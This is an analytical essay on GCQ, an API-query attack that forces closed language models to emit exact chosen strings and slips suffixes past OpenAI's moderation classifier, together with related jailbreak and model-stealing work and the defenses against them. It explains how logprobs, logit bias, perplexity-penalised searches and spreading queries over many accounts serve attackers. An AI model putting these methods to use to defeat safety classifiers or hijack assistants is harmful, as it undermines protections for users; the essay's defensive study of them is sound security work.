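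The "exact opening" column is the most useful one for judging GCQ. PAL got the chat model to write its chosen words for between 12% and 28% of the requests, while GCQ reached 86% on the completion model with a much smaller budget. The two attacks can't be compared directly, because PAL had to keep the harmful request in the prompt, started from a suffix built on its proxy, and used a different loss. But PAL's low figures and the argument about the starting prompt both suggest that getting exact words out of a chat model was probably a good deal harder than the headline result implies.

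The results also show that a jailbreak often succeeds without the model repeating the target opening word for word. The model repeated it exactly for only six of the 37 requests on which PAL jailbroke the newer version. In the other cases it might begin "Sure, here's" instead of "Sure, here is", or go straight to the requested letter or plan.

### What an exact sentence is worth

GCQ's results on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct measure how well an attacker can control the model's output. They don't measure whether an attacker can extract dangerous knowledge from a model, because the attacker chooses the exact string, such as a threat, before the attack and learns nothing when the model produces it.

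PAL's jailbreaks come closer to that, since the attacker doesn't write the answer in advance, but Sitawarin and colleagues report that the harmful answers posed no immediate threat. Instructions for a bomb or for ransomware were too vague for a non-expert to follow, and less useful than an internet search. The researchers were unsure whether the model lacked the knowledge or was toning down its answers. The model dates from 2023, so this finding is no reassurance about more capable ones.

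Hayase and colleagues answer the objection with the example of an assistant that writes commands a program then carries out, for instance to make a payment. The attacker gains by getting someone else's assistant to issue the command, even though they already knew the words.

This is a good answer in principle, and the experiments support part of it: a search can find a prompt that makes at least one commercial model output almost any short string. But none of the 574 targets was a tool call, and the attacker in these experiments wrote the entire prompt. Someone attacking another person's assistant would usually control only one email or web page in the prompt, alongside the developer's instructions and the user's messages. They could test the attack on their own account, but it would have to keep working when the surrounding text changed, and GCQ searched for prompts that worked in a single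 fixed setting.

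## What does the result mean for the robustness of deployed models?

Hayase and colleagues conclude that a defense can't protect a model merely by stopping prompts from transferring to it. A transfer attack can fail because the attacker doesn't find a prompt that works on the surrogate, or because the prompt doesn't carry over to the target model. A developer might try to make prompts less likely to carry over, for instance by training the model to resist those built on popular open models. That would do little against GCQ, which chooses prompts using the target model's loss.

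For the same reason, a low transfer rate, such as the 2% on Claude 2, is weak evidence that a model is robust. The rate could also be low because the surrogate was a poor match for the target.

How much this matters in practice depends on what the target's API returns. GCQ controlled the output of a closed model whose API exposed token probabilities. If an API returns only text, GCQ can't run as published, and blocking transfer is worthwhile again as one defense among several. This is consistent with Hayase et al., who object to defenses that rely "exclusively" on breaking transferability.

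Keeping the weights secret still makes an attack harder. The attacker pays for queries, and the company can monitor them, limit their rate or close the account. It can also change the API at any time, whereas it couldn't take back published weights. But secrecy doesn't make the model itself more robust. OpenAI published neither the weights nor the flagging thresholds of its moderation classifier, and Hayase and colleagues still found suffixes that got past it.

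### What the APIs stopped returning

OpenAI twice restricted access to the scores that GCQ needs. Around September 2023 it stopped reporting logprobs for text in the customer's prompt, and in March 2024 it stopped the logit bias from affecting which tokens the API listed. Hayase and colleagues wrote that the slower binary search still worked in May 2024. At ten calls per value instead of one, the average cost would have risen from 14 cents a sentence to roughly $1.40.

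OpenAI probably made the March change because of a different attack. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which shares four authors with the GCQ paper, describes how to copy the last layer of a closed model through its API. That layer multiplies an internal vector of *h* numbers by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the matrix's *h* columns. The vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens, while *h* is usually a few thousand. An attacker who collects more than *h* lists can count how many are linearly independent, which gives *h*, and can then work out the matrix up to an unknown linear transformation.

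Carlini and colleagues recovered this matrix for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the target of GCQ's main experiment, they recovered only *h*, for about $200, and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost $2,000. They told the affected companies before publishing and report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Their attack was about ten times cheaper when a caller could set a logit bias and see logprobs in the same request, a combination GCQ also needed.

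By late 2026 the newest models returned much less. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the logprob settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide, can't run with reasoning turned off, so developers can't get logprobs from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, and the guide implies that they accept the logprob settings when reasoning is off. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, still lists both logprobs and the logit bias, with a warning that support varies by model. Developers' own tests of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, gave conflicting results, so the official guidance is more useful.

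Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API call Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores logit bias and requests for logprobs, and the logprobs field in its responses is always empty.

Google added logprobs to Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Later, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer posted an API error message stating that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro didn't support them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, and someone replied that it was intended for all "3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but this one agrees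 with the error message.

None of these documents gives security as the reason. With reasoning models, logprobs would be less useful to GCQ anyway. Such a model writes a chain of reasoning *r* before its answer, so the probability of a target text *y* is an average over every chain it might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Logprobs for the answer would reflect only the chain of thought the model wrote on that call, so the attacker would need many calls to estimate the average for a single prompt. GCQ also scored each target token by appending the earlier ones to the prompt. This works when the model continues the text, but a chat model would treat those tokens as part of the user's message unless the API let the customer write the start of the reply.

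OpenAI has since retired both of its systems that Hayase and colleagues attacked. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 27 October 2025 for text-moderation-007 and 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct among its upcoming shutdowns. Researchers can still repeat the experiments on Vicuna and Llama Guard, whose weights are public, but not the ones on OpenAI's systems.

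### Hiding the scores

Hiding token probabilities is the most direct defense against GCQ, but it takes a useful feature away from honest customers. The developer who posted Google's error message, for example, had been using logprobs in a classifier built on Gemini. Carlini and colleagues note that people use logit bias to force a model's output into a fixed format or to imitate fine-tuning. They suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve some of these uses.

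Restricting the scores without removing them may not be enough. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that reports only the most likely token's logprob and only lets the caller lower a token's score by 1. Suppose the attacker lowers the score of a token whose probability is 0.01. This removes about 0.0063 of the total weight, so the top token's probability rises by about 0.6%, and the attacker can calculate the original 0.01 from that rise. The method is imprecise, and for a token with a probability of one in a million the rise would be less than one part in a million. It still recovered useful values with one query each.

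A company could also add random noise to the scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's logprobs already varied slightly between calls, and this hardly affected GCQ. The added noise would have to be many times larger, which would make the scores less useful to other users. If the API drew fresh noise for each call, an attacker could reduce it by averaging repeated calls, though a tenfold reduction would take 100 calls per value.

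Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as temperature, might leak the same information. Temperature controls how random the output is, and the newest APIs also give callers less control over it. Anthropic's compatibility layer rejects temperatures below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting when a GPT-6 model reasons. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores it, according to a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach.

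A model can be jailbroken even if its API returns only text. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, for example, uses only the target's answers. Hiding scores therefore does much more to stop attackers from controlling a model's exact wording than to stop them from getting harmful answers.

Moderation services are harder to protect this way because their customers often want the scores, for example to set their own thresholds. OpenAI's API reference describes a moderation setting with a "score" mode and a "block" mode. If "score" mode returns scores to the customer, as its name suggests, it gives an attacker the kind of feedback that Hayase and colleagues used against text-moderation-007.

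### Filtering out gibberish

Hayase and colleagues concede that a perplexity filter would detect their prompts. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a perplexity of around 100,000 or more, so a string of them stands out. A small model can calculate perplexity with little compute, but a perplexity filter would also flag some legitimate text, such as serial numbers and encoded data.

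The filter also has to examine the text in short stretches, because an average over a long document can hide a short suffix. If a 500-token document has a perplexity of 20, adding five random tokens at the end raises the average only to about 22, which is well within the normal range. Checking each stretch separately would reveal the suffix but also produce more false alarms.

The concession goes too far for some of GCQ's prompts. In 28% of cases, the starting prompt, which only repeated the target sentence, worked by itself. Repetition is very predictable, so these prompts should have a low perplexity and pass the filter. A moderation classifier would be more likely to catch them, since they contain the harmful sentence unaltered.

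Hayase and colleagues suggest that an attacker could adapt to the filter with techniques from AutoDAN, which writes readable prompts. AutoDAN elicited at most one of the exact sentences they targeted, so the adapted attack might lose much of GCQ's precision. Li and colleagues' later results give more reason to doubt the filter, because their prompts were in ordinary English and got closed chat models to produce the exact target sentence about a tenth of the time.

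### Limiting and watching queries

GCQ needs up to about 10,000 API calls for a 16-token target, at about 650 prompts per sentence and one call per target token, though early stopping can reduce the number. A rate limit would slow the attack, but ordinary businesses also make thousands of calls, and an attacker can divide the work among several accounts.

Carlini and colleagues discuss a narrower limit, on how many logit-bias requests the API accepts for any one prompt. This would work against their own attack, which sends the same prompt repeatedly. It would be less effective against GCQ, which changes the prompt each time and needs only a few calls for each version. To limit GCQ this way, the company would have to detect that the prompts were nearly the same. To stop attackers who use several accounts, the company would also have to pool records from all its customers, which Carlini and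 colleagues consider a significant privacy risk.

Rate limits are even less useful for protecting a moderation classifier. With 20-token suffixes, Hayase and colleagues got nearly every sentence past OpenAI's classifier within about 50 requests per sentence. A limit low enough to prevent that would make the service useless to a website that checks its users' comments. It also would not stop an attacker who already had a universal suffix.

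A company could instead look for the pattern of an attack. GCQ has a distinctive one, because it sends thousands of prompts that differ by a token or so, each followed by a slightly longer piece of the same sentence. Some legitimate use looks similar. For example, a business that sorts customer emails sends the same instructions every time with a different email attached. Carlini and colleagues also point out that other researchers have often defeated detectors of this kind, so a new detector would have to improve on them.

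If the company bans accounts that send suspicious requests, the attacker's main cost may be replacing accounts, which would make the 14 cents a sentence almost irrelevant. GCQ would be very vulnerable to these bans because its starting prompt and most of its scoring calls contain some or all of the harmful sentence. OpenAI's classifier flagged about two-thirds of the test sentences when they had no suffix. An attacker on a moderation service is much harder to identify because honest customers also send harmful text there.

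It is difficult for a model provider to ban an individual attacker who uses another company's app. OpenAI therefore asks developers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, such as a hashed email address, so that it can trace a violation to one user of the app. The identifier is optional, and an attacker who is also the developer can make up as many as they like. It works best against people who misuse an honest company's app and can't easily open new accounts there.

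### Checking inputs and outputs

Many services run classifiers on a model's input, its output, or both. The section on GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes classifiers that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while the model is writing. OpenAI warns that they sometimes block legitimate work and can pause an answer for several seconds. OpenAI is continually changing them to withstand "adversarial pressure", but the guide gives no figures on how well they withstand it.

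GCQ succeeded against two moderation classifiers, so classifiers can be attacked too, but the experiments made this easier by letting the attacker see the classifier's scores and write all the text it examined. Someone attacking a classifier inside a chat service would usually learn only whether it had blocked the answer, and attacks on image classifiers needed far more queries when the attacker saw only the final label.

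An output classifier has a further advantage, because it examines text that the model wrote. To attach an adversarial suffix to a harmful sentence, the attacker would have to make the model write the suffix as well. Adding a 20-token suffix to a 16-token sentence makes a 36-token target. With a 40-token prompt, scoring that target once takes 2,106 tokens instead of 776, according to the formula for GCQ's token use. The attacker would also have to find a suffix that fooled the classifier and a prompt that made the model reproduce it exactly. Hayase and colleagues attacked text generators and classifiers separately, so their results don't show how hard it would be to attack both together.

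Attacks that make a model output an exact string are most worrying when the model is an assistant that issues commands, and content classifiers are a poor defense in that case. A command to send $500 to an attacker contains no abuse or dangerous knowledge and may look exactly like one to pay the rent. An application can defend against this more reliably by asking the user to confirm each payment, though an assistant that asks too often is less useful.

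### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Testing only against GCQ as published could make most of these defenses look stronger than they are. GCQ doesn't try to keep perplexity low, so a perplexity filter would block most of the prompts it finds by search, and the developer might report that the attack's success rate had fallen almost to zero. That result would apply only to attackers who don't know about the filter.

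A fairer test would let the attacker redesign the search around the filter, for example by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss}(x) + \lambda \log \text{PPL}(x)$$

A larger *λ* makes the search favor readable prompts over ones that make the target more likely. If the attack still succeeds at some value of *λ*, the filter only made the model look robust. If it fails at every value, that is better evidence for the filter, though another search method might still succeed. Testers should also adapt the attack to the other defenses, spreading queries over many accounts if the defense counts them by account and trying attacks that need only text output if it hides scores.

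OpenAI's API changes have the same weakness as a filter tested only against GCQ. They removed the signal that one attack used but did not make the model less likely to write the harmful sentence when given the right prompt. The prompts Hayase and colleagues had found should have kept working until OpenAI changed or retired the model, because using a finished prompt takes one ordinary request and no logprobs.
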